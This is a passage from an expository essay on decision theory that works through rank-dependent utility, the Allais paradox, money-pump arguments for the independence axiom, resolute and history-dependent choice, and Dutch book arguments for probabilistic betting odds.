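Squaring is an artificial rule, but psychologists have seriously proposed weighting each probability separately, and Wakker cites examples going back to 1948. One motive was dissatisfaction with how expected utility theory explains caution. The theory attributes a dislike of risk to the utility of money. Wakker remarks that most people are briefly disappointed when they first hear this, because how much somebody values money seems a different matter from how they feel about risk. Weighting the probabilities looks like a more direct way to describe an attitude to risk.

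The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made separate weights central to prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people actually choose. Wakker credits them with pointing out the problem, though in 1989 he did not know who had noticed it first. Enrico Diecidue and Wakker (2001) later cited a short note, Fishburn (1978), *On Handa's "New Theory of Cardinal Utility"*.

The problem is usually stated in terms of stochastic dominance. One lottery dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every payoff level, and a higher chance of reaching some level. The ticket paying £100 or £101 dominates a certain £60. An agent can also end up with a dominated lottery without a sure loss. If it swaps a ticket paying £100 on red for one paying £99 on black, the new ticket is dominated by the old one, but the agent still gains from the swap if black comes up.

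The example of the £100 and £101 prizes does not work against Kahneman and Tversky's own formula. For a gamble between two gains, the formula treats the smaller gain as certain and weights only the chance of getting the extra. But they did not extend this treatment to gambles that might also pay nothing. For those, they assumed that people look over the options before valuing them and discard any they can see are dominated.

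This safeguard works for a single offer but can fail when there are two. Suppose the squaring agent adopts it and turns down the £60, because the ticket always pays more. The trader then offers to swap the ticket for one that pays nothing on red and £220 on black. Neither ticket dominates the other, and the agent values the new one at 0.25 × £220 = £55, so it swaps. The trader then offers £60 for the new ticket. That ticket might pay nothing, so it does not dominate £60, and the agent accepts. It has given up at least £100 for £60, as before. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that their theory allowed indirect violations of this sort.

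The safeguard makes the agent's preferences circular. It prefers £60 to the £220 ticket, the £220 ticket to the original one, and the original one to £60. With foresight it would refuse the first swap, but it would still pay in Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's Upfront Money Pump.

### Weighting the chance of doing at least so well

The economist John Quiggin found a better repair in 1982. His agent ranks the prizes and weights the chance of getting each prize or a better one. He called the theory anticipated utility, and most economists now call it rank-dependent utility.

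Using the squaring rule, the repaired agent values the original ticket at £100.25, so it refuses the trader's £60. It is certain to get at least £100, and 1² is 1, so it counts the first £100 in full. It has a 50 per cent chance of getting £1 more, and 0.5² is 0.25, so it adds 25p. The table shows how the two valuations change as the prize on black falls.

| Prize on black, with £100 on red | Squaring each probability | Squaring the chance of doing at least so well |
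|---|---|---|
| £110 | £52.50 | £102.50 |
| £101 | £50.25 | £100.25 |
| £100.01 | £50.00 | £100.00 |
| £100 | £100.00 | £100.00 |

For the general definition, list the prizes from best to worst as x₁ to xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The rank-dependent utility of the lottery is

w(p₁)u(x₁) + [w(p₁ + p₂) − w(p₁)]u(x₂) + … + [1 − w(p₁ + … + pₙ₋₁)]u(xₙ)

Each prize's weight is the increase in the weighted chance when we include that prize, and the weights always add up to one. On the original ticket, the better prize gets a weight of 0.25 and the worse one 0.75. For a lottery paying £100 with probability 0.2, £50 with probability 0.5 and nothing with probability 0.3, the weights are 0.04, 0.45 and 0.51. If utility is simply money, the agent values this lottery at £4 + £22.50 = £26.50, although it pays £45 on average.

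The agent weights the chance of getting a given outcome or better, but it could instead weight the chance of getting that outcome or worse. Wakker shows that every rule of one kind has an equivalent of the other kind that produces the same choices.

The repaired agent, which values money at face value and weights only the chances, fits a family of theories that the economist Menahem Yaari developed. EconPort's *The Dual Theory* contrasts this approach with expected utility, which takes probabilities at face value and lets the value of money vary. The philosopher Lara Buchak lets both vary and defends the resulting choices as rational. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (Neth 2019) illustrates her theory with two people who value money at face value and agree that a coin is fair. Alice will pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, while Bob will pay only 10 cents. In Buchak's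 theory, Bob still believes the chance of heads is one half, but he gives it a weight of 0.1 because he cares more about the worse outcome.

Even with Quiggin's repair, the squaring agent does not maximise expected utility. The repaired agent likes £25 exactly as much as a 50 per cent chance of £100. It values a gamble that pays £100 on red and £25 on black at £25 + 0.25 × £75 = £43.75. If the £25 prize is replaced with a 50 per cent chance of £100, the gamble becomes a 75 per cent chance of £100, which the agent values at 0.75² × £100 = £56.25. An expected utility maximiser that was also indifferent between £25 and a 50 per cent chance of £100 would value the two gambles equally.

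### Trades completed before the spin

Rank-dependent utility respects dominance whenever a higher chance gets a higher weight. The value of a lottery is the utility of the worst payoff plus, for each step up to the next payoff, the gain in utility times the weight on the chance of getting at least that next payoff. A dominating lottery has at least as high a chance at every step and a higher chance at some step, so its value is higher.

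This protects the agent from more than the single offer of £60. Take any agent that ranks whole positions on a single scale, where a position is everything it stands to receive at each possible result of the spin. Suppose the scale respects dominance, and the agent judges each trade by the total position it would be left with. Let P₀ be its position at the start and P₁ to Pₙ its positions after each trade, with all the trades completed before the wheel spins. The agent accepts a trade only if the new position is at least as high on its scale V, so

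V(P₀) ≤ V(P₁) ≤ … ≤ V(Pₙ)

If P₀ dominated Pₙ, then V(P₀) would be greater than V(Pₙ), which is impossible. So no series of trades can leave the agent with a position dominated by the one it started with. This rules out a sure loss, because a position that is worse than the starting one in every possible case is dominated by it.

The proof does not require the agent to foresee anything. A naive agent could still miss a gain by accepting £70 for its old bicycle just before somebody offers £80. An agent that knows all the offers in advance avoids this too, by working backwards from the last offer and always choosing the branch that leads to the higher position. It finishes with the highest position it could have reached, so no other reachable position dominates that one.

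The requirement to judge total positions changes the prices Bob will accept. Suppose he owns a ticket that pays $1 on heads and another that pays $1 on tails, which together guarantee him a dollar. If he sells the heads ticket for 90 cents, he has 90 cents for certain and a 50 per cent chance of another dollar. He values that position at 90 + 10 = 100 cents, so 90 cents is the lowest price he will accept. He will then sell the other ticket for 10 cents or more, and he finishes with at least his dollar. If he priced each ticket by itself, he would sell the pair for 20 cents.

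Many theories besides Quiggin's meet these conditions. Starmer (2000), in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, counted well over ten alternatives to expected utility. Most of those that appeared from the late 1970s onwards drop independence but keep a single continuous ranking of lotteries and satisfy dominance. Economists are still extending Quiggin's version. For example, Laeven and Stadje (2023, revised March 2026) adapt it to gambles whose probabilities the agent doesn't know.

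Omohundro's claim that every departure from expected utility exposes an agent to loss therefore needs more than trades made before the spin. Economists had made a similar claim before him, that anyone who violates independence could be induced to "make book against himself". Green (1987), in *"Making book against oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, calls this an "early but incorrect" defence of expected utility that people often quoted but apparently nobody had written down. Green's own method of exploiting an agent that respects dominance requires an outsider who can return partway through the gamble, once the agent has learned part of the result, and offer to replace the rest with a new lottery.

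## An agent whose roulette choices break the independence axiom

Green's outsider, who returns partway through a gamble, needs an agent that breaks independence. The French economist Maurice Allais described the best-known way of doing so in 1953. Imagine a fair wheel with 100 pockets, and four tickets that pay as follows:

| Ticket | Pocket 1 | Pockets 2–11 | Pockets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
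| Mixed ticket | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 11% ticket | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| 10% ticket | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

People choose first between the sure million and the mixed ticket, then between the 11% ticket and the 10% ticket. Neth notes that many take the sure million and the 10% ticket. Someone who can have a million dollars for certain may not want even a 1% risk of getting nothing. With either of the other two tickets they will probably get nothing anyway, so they may as well try for the bigger prize.

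No utility function fits both answers. Set the utility of nothing at 0 and of $1 million at 1, and let u be the utility of $5 million. An expected utility maximiser takes the sure million over the mixed ticket only if 1 > 0.10u + 0.89, or equivalently 0.11 > 0.10u. It takes the 10% ticket over the 11% ticket only if 0.10u > 0.11, which contradicts the first condition.

The table shows how these answers break independence. Within each choice, the two tickets pay the same in pockets 12 to 100, so only the first eleven pockets should matter. In those pockets, the 11% ticket pays the same as the sure million, and the 10% ticket pays the same as the mixed ticket. Anyone who prefers the sure million should therefore prefer the 11% ticket.

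*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version with smaller sums. In it, people prefer a certain £1,000 to a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of £1,000 and a 19 per cent chance of £1,200, but prefer a 19 per cent chance of £1,200 to a 20 per cent chance of £1,000.

Quiggin's rank-dependent theory allows both answers. Suppose an agent has utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million. It gives chances of 0.10, 0.11, 10/11 and 0.99 the weights 0.09, 0.095, 0.8 and 0.9. It then values the tickets like this:

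- Sure million: 1
- Mixed ticket: 0.09 × 1.2 + (0.9 − 0.09) × 1 = 0.918
- 11% ticket: 0.095 × 1 = 0.095
- 10% ticket: 0.09 × 1.2 = 0.108

Because this agent respects stochastic dominance, a trader has to wait until it has learned something about where the ball landed.

### Swapping a ticket and swapping it back

The agent holds the 11% ticket, and a trader offers to swap it for the 10% ticket for a fee of $1,000. The fee is small compared with the prizes, so the agent accepts. The croupier then spins the wheel and announces only whether the ball is in pockets 1 to 11.

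If the ball is not in pockets 1 to 11, the agent gets nothing, as it would have with its original ticket, and it has lost $1,000. If the ball is in those pockets, the agent holds a prospect, X, with ten chances in eleven of winning $5 million. The agent values X at 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 and a certain $1 million at 1, so it pays the trader another $1,000 to swap X for $1 million. Its original ticket would have paid $1 million in the same pockets. The agent has therefore paid either $1,000 or $2,000 for what it already had. The trader takes no risk, because he can use the agent's old ticket to pay the million.

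The agent might have preferred X at that point. If it gave a 10/11 chance a weight of 0.9, it would value X at 1.08. The trader would then start with an agent that holds the mixed ticket and charge it $1,000 to swap the ticket for a sure $1 million. If the ball lands in pockets 12 to 100, the agent receives $1 million, which the mixed ticket would also have paid. If the ball lands in pockets 1 to 11, the agent pays another $1,000 to swap its certain million for X, which leaves it with the mixed ticket's prizes. If the agent is indifferent between X and $1 million, the trader can pay it a cent to swap and keep the rest of the first fee.

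So if the trader knows how the agent compares X with $1 million, he can always choose a pump that works. But he has to assume that this comparison doesn't depend on which ticket the agent started with, or on what the other 89 pockets would have paid. Most of the dispute about independence concerns this assumption.

The Allais answers can be consistent with expected utility if the outcomes include more than the money shown in the table. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that a person who turns down a near-certain million and gets nothing may also feel frustrated. With a utility of 1.2 for $5 million, the frustrated outcome needs a utility below −1 to justify taking the sure million, so the frustration must lower utility by more than a million dollars raises it. An agent that feels this much frustration maximises expected utility over the more detailed outcomes, and the trader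 can't pump it. If it expects to be frustrated when the ball lands in pocket 1 after the croupier's announcement, it keeps the 11% ticket. If not, it buys the 10% ticket and keeps X. The pumps remain a problem for an agent that gives the Allais answers but cares only about money.

### Paying to remove an option

An agent with foresight would refuse to swap the 11% ticket for the 10% ticket, because it foresees that it would later swap back. But the trader can make money from this foresight.

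Suppose the agent already owns the 10% ticket, and the trader tells it in advance that if the ball lands in pockets 1 to 11, he will offer $1 million for X, at a fee of $1,000. The agent knows that it would accept, so its ticket has in effect become an 11% ticket, which it values at about 0.095 instead of 0.108. It would therefore pay the trader not to make the offer. If the agent gives equal weight to every dollar up to the first million and every dollar it takes out of its savings, it will pay up to about $13,000. It could have kept the same ticket for nothing by turning down the later offer.

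*Money-Pump Arguments* uses this pump against violations of independence. Like the Upfront Money Pump, it ends as soon as the agent pays, so Gustafsson does not need to assume anything about how the agent would behave after a mistake.

People can have ordinary reasons to pay for fewer options. A dieter might pay a hotel to empty the minibar because he expects to have less willpower at midnight than at noon. The agent with the 10% ticket already knows what it will prefer if the ball lands in pockets 1 to 11, and that preference conflicts with what it wants now, even though it expects no loss of willpower and no surprising information.

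Allais did not ask people to compare X with a certain million, so one could accept his two answers without taking a view on that comparison. Gustafsson has another pump that requires only the two answers. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent the 11% ticket on heads and the mixed ticket on tails. After the toss, the trader will offer, for $1,000, to exchange the 11% ticket for the 10% ticket or the mixed ticket for the sure million. An agent with Allais's preferences would accept either offer.

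Before the toss, however, the agent sees no point in the exchanges. With or without them, it has a 5 per cent chance of $5 million, a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 45 per cent chance of nothing, but they leave it $1,000 poorer. An agent that foresees the exchanges would rather pay $500 before the toss to stop the trader from coming back. It then ends up $500 worse off than if it had refused every offer, wherever the coin and the ball land.

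These pumps work against agents whose preferences reverse. Expected utility theory needs a stronger form of independence, which also excludes an agent that prefers $1 million to X but is indifferent between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and an 11 per cent chance of X. Gustafsson argues in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* that different versions of the axiom need different assumptions to defend them. To extend the pump to the indifferent agent, he replaces the $1 million with a slightly smaller sum that the agent would still prefer to X, say $999,000. An 11 per cent chance of $999,000 is worse than an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, so the agent should prefer an 11 per cent chance of X to an 11 per cent chance of $999,000. Its preferences now reverse, so the earlier pump works. This extra step relies on transitivity and stochastic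 dominance, and the full argument also relies on completeness.

### What Green's theorems rule out

Green asked which preferences a trader can exploit in this way. His agent ranks all money lotteries on a continuous scale and respects stochastic dominance. The trader knows the agent's preferences and can make an offer at every stage of a gamble. The agent accepts any replacement it likes at least as much as its current gamble, without considering what the trader may offer next.

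If the agent's preferences satisfy independence, no series of offers can leave it with a lottery that its starting position dominates. If they break independence anywhere, there is at least one gamble that lets the outsider exploit the agent. When the agent holds that gamble and the outsider can observe its result, the outsider can trade so that he never loses money and sometimes gains. The 11% ticket is such a gamble for the agent above. But the theorem doesn't imply that every agent who breaks independence holds such a gamble, or ever will.

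The result is different for an agent that starts with a guaranteed sum. The outsider can then trade the agent down to something dominated only if the agent prefers some mixture of two lotteries to each of them. Green calls preferences without this feature quasi-convex.

The rank-dependent agent above can fail this test. Suppose its utility rises evenly up to $1 million, so that it is indifferent between $95,000 and the 11% ticket, and that it gives a weight of 0.16 to a chance of about 19 per cent. It has $96,000, and the outsider offers to exchange this for a spin of a wheel with eleven pockets. One pocket pays $95,000 and the other ten each pay an 11% ticket. The spin gives a 10 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1/11 chance of $95,000, which the agent values at 0.09 + (0.16 − 0.09) × 0.095, or about 0.0967. It values its $96,000 at only 0.096, so it accepts. After the spin it has either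 $95,000 or an 11% ticket, which it will sell for $95,000, so it loses $1,000 whatever the wheel does.

Other agents break independence but pass the test. One is the agent that squares the chance of getting at least a given payoff. If $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 1.25, this agent values the 10% ticket at 0.0125 and the 11% ticket at 0.0121. It values the mixed ticket at about 0.98, less than a certain $1 million, so it gives both of Allais's answers. When two lotteries are mixed, the chance of getting at least a given payoff is an average of its chances in the two lotteries. The square of an average is never greater than the average of the squares, so this agent never values a mixture above both lotteries. Green's outsider therefore cannot lead it from a certain sum to anything dominated by that sum.

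Green concludes that he has a strong argument for quasi-convexity but only a qualified one for independence. Even the argument for quasi-convexity assumes that the agent considers only the current offer and judges what remains of a gamble as if it were a new gamble.

### Hammond's premise about decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond left out the trader in a 1988 paper, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*. He represented decisions as trees, with branches for the agent's choices and for chance events, and asked what follows if only consequences matter. The philosopher Isaac Levi quotes the paper's opening claim that it is an "almost unquestioned hypothesis" of decision theory that acts are valued by their consequences.

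To derive independence, Hammond considers an agent that will get lottery N unless a certain event happens, in which case it will get either L or M. The agent might have to choose between L and M before it knows whether the event has happened, or it might be able to wait and choose only if it has. Hammond assumes that the agent's behaviour has the same consequences in both arrangements, because both make the same final lotteries available. He also assumes that an agent that waits will choose between L and M as it would if that were its whole decision problem. The agent therefore takes L over M exactly when it takes the mixture of L and N over the mixture of M and N, which is the independence axiom.

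These assumptions are stronger than the hypothesis that Levi quotes. An agent with Allais's preferences also values its acts by their consequences, since it considers only the sums of money and their probabilities. But it considers all the possible consequences together, whereas Hammond's agent, after the croupier's announcement, considers only those that are still possible, whatever ticket it bought.

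The argument is still in use. In an August forum post, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, Grilo (2026) shared a summary of the 1988 paper and reported that Hammond considers his later work an advance on it. In that later work, *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) again considers every finite decision tree together with the smaller trees that remain after each move. An agent that pays to remove an option has something to regret, but it is less clear what an agent should regret if it planned to keep X, kept it, and paid nobody.

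### Keeping to the plan

A resolute agent with the 10% ticket decides before the spin that it will refuse to swap X for $1 million, and it does refuse if the ball lands in pockets 1 to 11. It then has a ten in eleven chance of winning $5 million, so it has not suffered a sure loss, though it may wish it had taken the million if it ends up with nothing.

No pump of this kind works against such an agent. It carries out the plan it ranked highest at the start, and no other available plan dominates that one, because the agent's ranking respects dominance. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this way of choosing in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

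In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson asks why the resolute agent refuses the million once the time comes. If it still prefers the million, it acts against its own preference, which Gustafsson considers irrational because that preference already takes account of everything the agent cares about. A defender could answer that the agent does better by keeping to its plan than it would have done without one. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to make the plan, but that the agent is now choosing between X and a million dollars, and it prefers the million.

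Perhaps making the plan changed the agent's preference, so that it now wants to keep X. Gustafsson thinks this concedes the argument, since an agent that has to replace its preferences to avoid paying had the wrong preferences to begin with. Or perhaps the plan leaves the agent unable to accept the million. He finds this implausible, because people who have made a plan can usually still abandon it. He also treats a plan that changes the agent's preferences or removes its options as an extra choice at the start, which the original problem did not include. The trader could charge so much for that choice that it would not be worth taking.

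The agent could also value keeping to its plans as an end in itself. Then "X, having kept to the plan" is a different outcome from X. Gustafsson replies that having once decided to do something is not in itself a reason to do it, and that the reasons behind the decision no longer apply. A more cautious policy of keeping to a plan unless one prefers to abandon it doesn't help here, because the agent does prefer to abandon the plan for the million.

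This is a strong case against resolute choice if rational agents must always act on their preferences about what remains. But it doesn't show that the resolute agent loses anything. In the original problem, where the trader charges nothing for making a plan, the resolute agent keeps its ticket and its money, while the agent that satisfies Gustafsson's standard pays up to about $13,000 to avoid an offer it could have declined. If we judge agents by the resources they waste, there is no obvious reason to prefer the one who pays.

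### Counting the risks already run

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives the agent a reason to keep X that does not depend on willpower. He argues that a risk can still matter after it has failed to materialise. The agent with the 10% ticket has borne an 89 per cent risk that the ball would land in pockets 12 to 100 and leave them with nothing. In Machina's view, that risk is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", and it can affect what the agent wants now, just as yesterday's dinner can affect what a person wants today.

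Such an agent still evaluates the whole wheel after the croupier's announcement. Keeping X means having held a 10% ticket, worth 0.108, while swapping means having held an 11% ticket, worth 0.095, so the agent prefers to keep X. If pockets 12 to 100 would have paid $1 million, the same agent would choose $1 million over X, because the sure million is worth 1 and the mixed ticket is worth 0.918. Its preference between X and $1 million depends on what the other pockets would have paid, so the trader can't use one fixed preference to build his pumps.

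*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* retells a story of Machina's in which this attitude looks natural. A mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child, because the toss is fair. Suppose Abbie wins. If the mother considered only what could still happen, she would rather toss again than hand over the treat, and the same would be true after every toss. Someone who charged her a penny a toss could take all her money. Real parents toss once, because they remember that both children have had their chance.

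The mother's case is easier than Allais's, however, because we can describe her outcomes more fully. She prefers "Abbie gets the treat after a fair toss" to "Abbie gets the treat because I chose her", and once we treat these as different outcomes, her choice fits expected utility. We can't do this for somebody who cares only about money, who has to explain why the payments attached to pockets where the ball did not land should affect a choice between two sums of money now.

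In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Buchak gives part of an answer by arguing that a rational agent may care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as its worst result or the spread of its results. These features do not belong to any single outcome, so an agent that cares about them will not assess each part of the wheel separately. But this leaves open which gamble counts as the whole after the croupier's announcement. If it is the original gamble, the agent can follow Machina and pay nothing, but if it is the gamble that remains, the agent sometimes has to pay to remove an option.

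Someone who accepts Buchak's view can defend either course. If the agent values the shape of a gamble for its own sake, paying the trader to go away gets it something it wants, a gamble with the shape it prefers. If it cares only about the money it ends up with, and its preferences between gambles are a way of pursuing money, then the gamble it began with was as much a means to money as the gamble that remains. It may therefore reasonably go on judging by the first gamble, and it has no need to pay.

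Machina's agent does have a lot to remember. Two people with the same savings and tastes could face the same choice between X and $1 million, and choose differently because of what a wheel might have paid them an hour ago. There is also no obvious reason to consider only the last hour. An agent that takes account of every risk it has run would need to know its whole history, including what it would have done in situations that never arose. In the example with the coin toss, it must remember that the coin could have come up tails and whether it would then have bought the sure million.

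A long history would also make such an agent look more like an expected utility maximiser. Suppose an agent squares its chance of getting at least a given amount, and has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a certain choice. In all other cases, it has an even chance of £100. If it reaches the choice and takes a gamble with chance p of £100, its overall chance of £100 is 0.4995 + 0.001p. Squaring this gives about 0.2495 + 0.000999p + 0.000001p². The last term is so small that the agent gives an even chance at this point a weight of about 0.49975, almost exactly half that of a certainty, rather than its usual 0.25. It still breaks independence when it judges the whole gamble, but someone who watched only this choice would barely notice.

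### Valuing a gamble stage by stage

An agent with Allais's preferences can also escape the first pump by treating a gamble in two stages as different from a gamble in one. It first values X, at 0.96, and then values an 11 per cent chance of X at 0.095 × 0.96 = 0.0912. That is below the 0.095 it assigns to the 11% ticket, so it never buys a 10% ticket whose result the croupier will reveal in two steps. It would still pay for the same ticket if the croupier announced the exact pocket at once, because it values a simple 10 per cent chance of $5 million at 0.108.

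This agent's later choices match its plan, and it can ignore pockets where the ball did not land. But if it holds the 10% ticket and expects an announcement about the first eleven pockets, it will pay the croupier to give the full result at once instead, although the ticket pays the same in every pocket either way. The payment is a sure loss of money. It is not a loss by the agent's own standards if the agent finds the two-stage version unpleasant, but it is if the agent cares only about money.

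### How much of independence the argument assumes

A forum post called *On The Independence Axiom* compares independence with Euclid's fifth postulate, which mathematicians found they could drop without contradiction. The comparison is fair as far as consistency goes, since Quiggin's theory is consistent and satisfies stochastic dominance. But the pumps are meant to show that an agent whose preferences violate independence will pay for something it could have had for nothing, and an agent can do that even if its preferences are consistent.

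The agent pays in these pumps because its preferences break independence and, after each announcement, it considers only what can still happen. Looking only forward does not guarantee independence, since the agent that pays the trader to go away also looks only forward, as Gustafsson requires, and still breaks the axiom. Hammond's proof shows that the axiom follows if we also require the agent's choices to lead to the same result whether it makes them before or after the announcement. The pumps support this second requirement by showing how an agent that meets only the first loses money.

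The argument takes for granted that a rational agent ignores the pockets where the ball did not land. People with Allais's preferences have more reason to dispute this than the other half of the argument, because they prefer the sure million for how all 100 pockets pay together. If they must ignore pockets 12 to 100 once an announcement rules them out, then the shared payments in those pockets should not have mattered to them before it either. Someone who finds this obvious probably accepted independence already.

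Gustafsson can accept this, because he argues for the forward-looking requirement separately, and his objections to resolute choice carry some weight for human beings, who often abandon their plans. Omohundro's claim is harder to defend. He said that an agent that does not maximise expected utility will lose resources with no benefit. But an agent that gives both of Allais's answers loses nothing if it makes a plan and keeps to it. At the roulette wheel, his claim holds only for agents that break independence and cannot or will not let their earlier plans or past risks affect what they do next.

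## A bettor whose horse-race odds do not fit together

At the roulette wheel, everybody agreed on the probabilities, and agents lost money because of how they used them. A bettor at a horse race has to supply his own probabilities, so he can also lose money because those probabilities do not fit together.

Suppose Comet, Bramble and Dancer are the only runners and exactly one of them will win. A ticket on a horse pays $1 if that horse wins and nothing otherwise. A bettor offers to buy or sell tickets at 50 cents for Comet, 40 cents for Bramble and 30 cents for Dancer. A bookmaker sells him one ticket on each horse for a total of $1.20. Whichever horse wins, the bettor collects $1, so he loses 20 cents.

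If the bettor's prices were 40, 25 and 15 cents, the bookmaker would buy one ticket on each horse from him for a total of 80 cents. The bettor would owe $1 on the winner and would again lose 20 cents. With tickets that paid $1,000, he would lose $200.

The bookmaker needs to know the three prices but nothing about the horses. Racecourse bookmakers also quote prices that add up to more than $1, but they avoid a sure loss because they only sell bets at those prices.

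### The theorem of Ramsey and de Finetti

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently worked out what conditions prices must meet to avoid this. According to Gillies in *The subjective theory*, Ramsey wrote his paper in 1926 but died in 1930, aged 26, and it came out the following year. De Finetti had a complete account by 1928 and published first. Gillies bases his own exposition on de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937).

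Both men used bets to measure belief. Ramsey doubted that we could measure a belief by how strongly we feel it, because we have hardly any feelings about the things we take for granted. He proposed measuring it by how far we are prepared to act on it. Betting is one way of acting on a belief, and he thought "all our lives we are in a sense betting". Someone going to the station, for example, is betting that the train will run.

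A bettor's prices for $1 tickets are probabilities if they meet three conditions:

- No ticket has a negative price.
- A ticket that is certain to pay costs $1.
- If two events cannot both happen, a ticket on "one or the other" costs as much as the two separate tickets together.

The Dutch book theorem is that if a bettor's prices break any of these conditions, some set of bets at those prices will lose him money whatever happens. If he puts a negative price on a ticket, he will pay somebody to take it from him and may owe them $1 as well. If he prices a certain $1 at 90 cents, the bookmaker buys it from him, and if he prices it at $1.10, the bookmaker sells it to him.

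The bettor breaks the third condition if he prices Comet at 50 cents and Dancer at 30 cents, but a ticket on "Comet or Dancer" at 70 cents. The bookmaker sells him the two separate tickets for 80 cents and buys the combined ticket from him for 70. If Comet or Dancer wins, the bettor collects $1 and pays out $1. If Bramble wins, nobody pays anything. He loses 10 cents in every case. If he had priced the combined ticket at 90 cents, the bookmaker would have made the opposite trades.

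### Why probabilities are safe

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that a bookmaker cannot guarantee a loss for someone whose odds already follow the rules of probability. If he could, the theorem would be a poor reason to adopt probabilities.

Suppose the bettor's prices are probabilities. He gives some event probability p and pays p dollars for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens. By his own odds, he has a chance p of gaining 1 − p dollars and a chance 1 − p of losing p dollars, so his expected gain is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0. It is also zero if he sells the ticket, or if the ticket pays a different sum and he scales the price to match.

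Now let him make any finite number of such bets. Let G₁, G₂ and G₃ be his total gains if Comet, Bramble or Dancer wins, and let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be his probabilities for the three horses. Since every bet has an expected gain of zero, so does the whole set:

p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + p₃G₃ = 0

If he lost money whichever horse won, all three gains would be negative. The probabilities are never negative and add up to one, so the probability-weighted sum of the gains would be negative too, which is a contradiction. He must therefore at least break even in some case.

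Suppose his prices are 50 cents for Comet, 30 for Bramble and 20 for Dancer. He buys two Comet tickets for a total of $1 and sells a Dancer ticket for 20 cents. He gains $1.20 if Comet wins, loses 80 cents if Bramble wins and loses $1.80 if Dancer wins. The sum of these amounts, weighted by his prices in dollars, is 60 − 24 − 36 = 0 cents.

He can still make a bet that he might lose and cannot win. If he is so sure Dancer will lose that he gives away Dancer tickets, he loses $1 on each ticket if Dancer wins and breaks even if another horse wins, so this is not a sure loss.

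The proof also requires the number of bets to be finite. The philosopher Vann McGee described an infinite series of bets that each look favourable to an expected-utility maximiser whose utility has no upper limit, but that together guarantee a loss. Nobody could place and settle infinitely many bets, so this loss could not happen in practice.

### Odds that are consistent but wrong

A bettor can have consistent odds and still misjudge the horses' chances. Suppose he prices a ticket that pays $1 if the horse wins at 60 cents for Comet, 30 for Bramble and 10 for Dancer, but Comet wins only three in ten races of this kind. If he keeps buying Comet tickets at his own price, he loses an average of 30 cents per ticket. But no bookmaker can guarantee him a loss in a single race, since Comet might win.

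De Finetti used to ask his students for their odds on Italian football matches. He also invited the porter, and Gillies reports that the porter was nearly always the most successful, because he knew the most about football. Even a student whose odds added up, and who was therefore safe from a Dutch book, would probably have done worse than the porter.

Inconsistent odds can also make money. If the bettor with prices of 50, 40 and 30 cents sells all three tickets at those prices, he receives $1.20 and pays out $1. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book" and asks why the prospect of a sure gain does not cancel that of a sure loss. He starts from the fact that people also accept bets at better prices than their own. A bettor with consistent prices of 50, 30 and 20 cents would buy the three tickets at 45, 25 and 15 cents and gain 15 cents whichever horse won. Both bettors can therefore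 make sure gains, but only the inconsistent one will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose.

### Odds that change badly after news

A bettor whose odds are consistent at every moment can still lose money if he plans to change them in the wrong way. Suppose he gives a wet track a probability of 0.5 and "Comet wins and the track is wet" a probability of 0.3. His probability that Comet wins given a wet track is then 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. The standard rule for learning, conditionalisation, requires him to price Comet at 60 cents if he learns only that the track is wet, but he plans to price it at 50 cents.

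Before anyone has seen the track, the bookmaker sells the bettor a conditional bet on Comet for 60 cents. It pays $1 if Comet wins on a wet track, and the bookmaker refunds the price if the track is dry. The price is fair by the bettor's odds, since he could build the same bet from two 30-cent tickets, one paying $1 if Comet wins on a wet track and the other paying 60 cents if the track is dry. The bookmaker also sells him a 5-cent ticket that pays 10 cents if the track is wet. If the track is wet, the bookmaker buys back the bet on Comet at the bettor's new price of 50 cents.

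| | Dry track | Wet track |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet on Comet | 0 | −60 cents |
| Selling it back | 0 | +50 cents |
| Ticket on a wet track | −5 cents | +5 cents |
| Total | −5 cents | −5 cents |

The bettor loses 10 cents by buying at 60 cents and selling at 50, but only if the track is wet. The small ticket spreads this loss over wet and dry tracks. In general, the sure loss equals the gap between the conditional probability and the planned price, multiplied by the probability of the news. Here the loss is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 cents on a $1 ticket. If the bettor planned to price Comet at 70 cents, the bookmaker would reverse all the bets.

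David Lewis devised this strategy, and Paul Teller first reported it in 1973. Bas van Fraassen later pointed out that it works only if the bookmaker knows beforehand how the bettor will change his odds. If the bettor has no plan, goes by how he feels when the news arrives, and then prices Comet at 70 cents, the same bets earn him 15 cents on a wet track. The strategy is therefore a stronger argument against planning to break the rule than against breaking it without planning to.

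Foresight also protects the bettor, as it protected the agent with Allais's preferences. If he foresees that he will sell at 50 cents, he will not pay 60. But, as with that agent, the bookmaker can charge him for this foresight. Suppose the bettor already owns the ticket on "Comet and wet", which he values at 30 cents, and the bookmaker says he will offer 51 cents for it if the track is wet. The bettor knows he would accept, so the ticket is now worth only 0.5 × 51 = 25.5 cents to him. He would therefore pay up to 4.5 cents to cancel the offer, even though he could refuse it when it came. A resolute bettor would refuse it, so the dispute about resolute choice applies here too.

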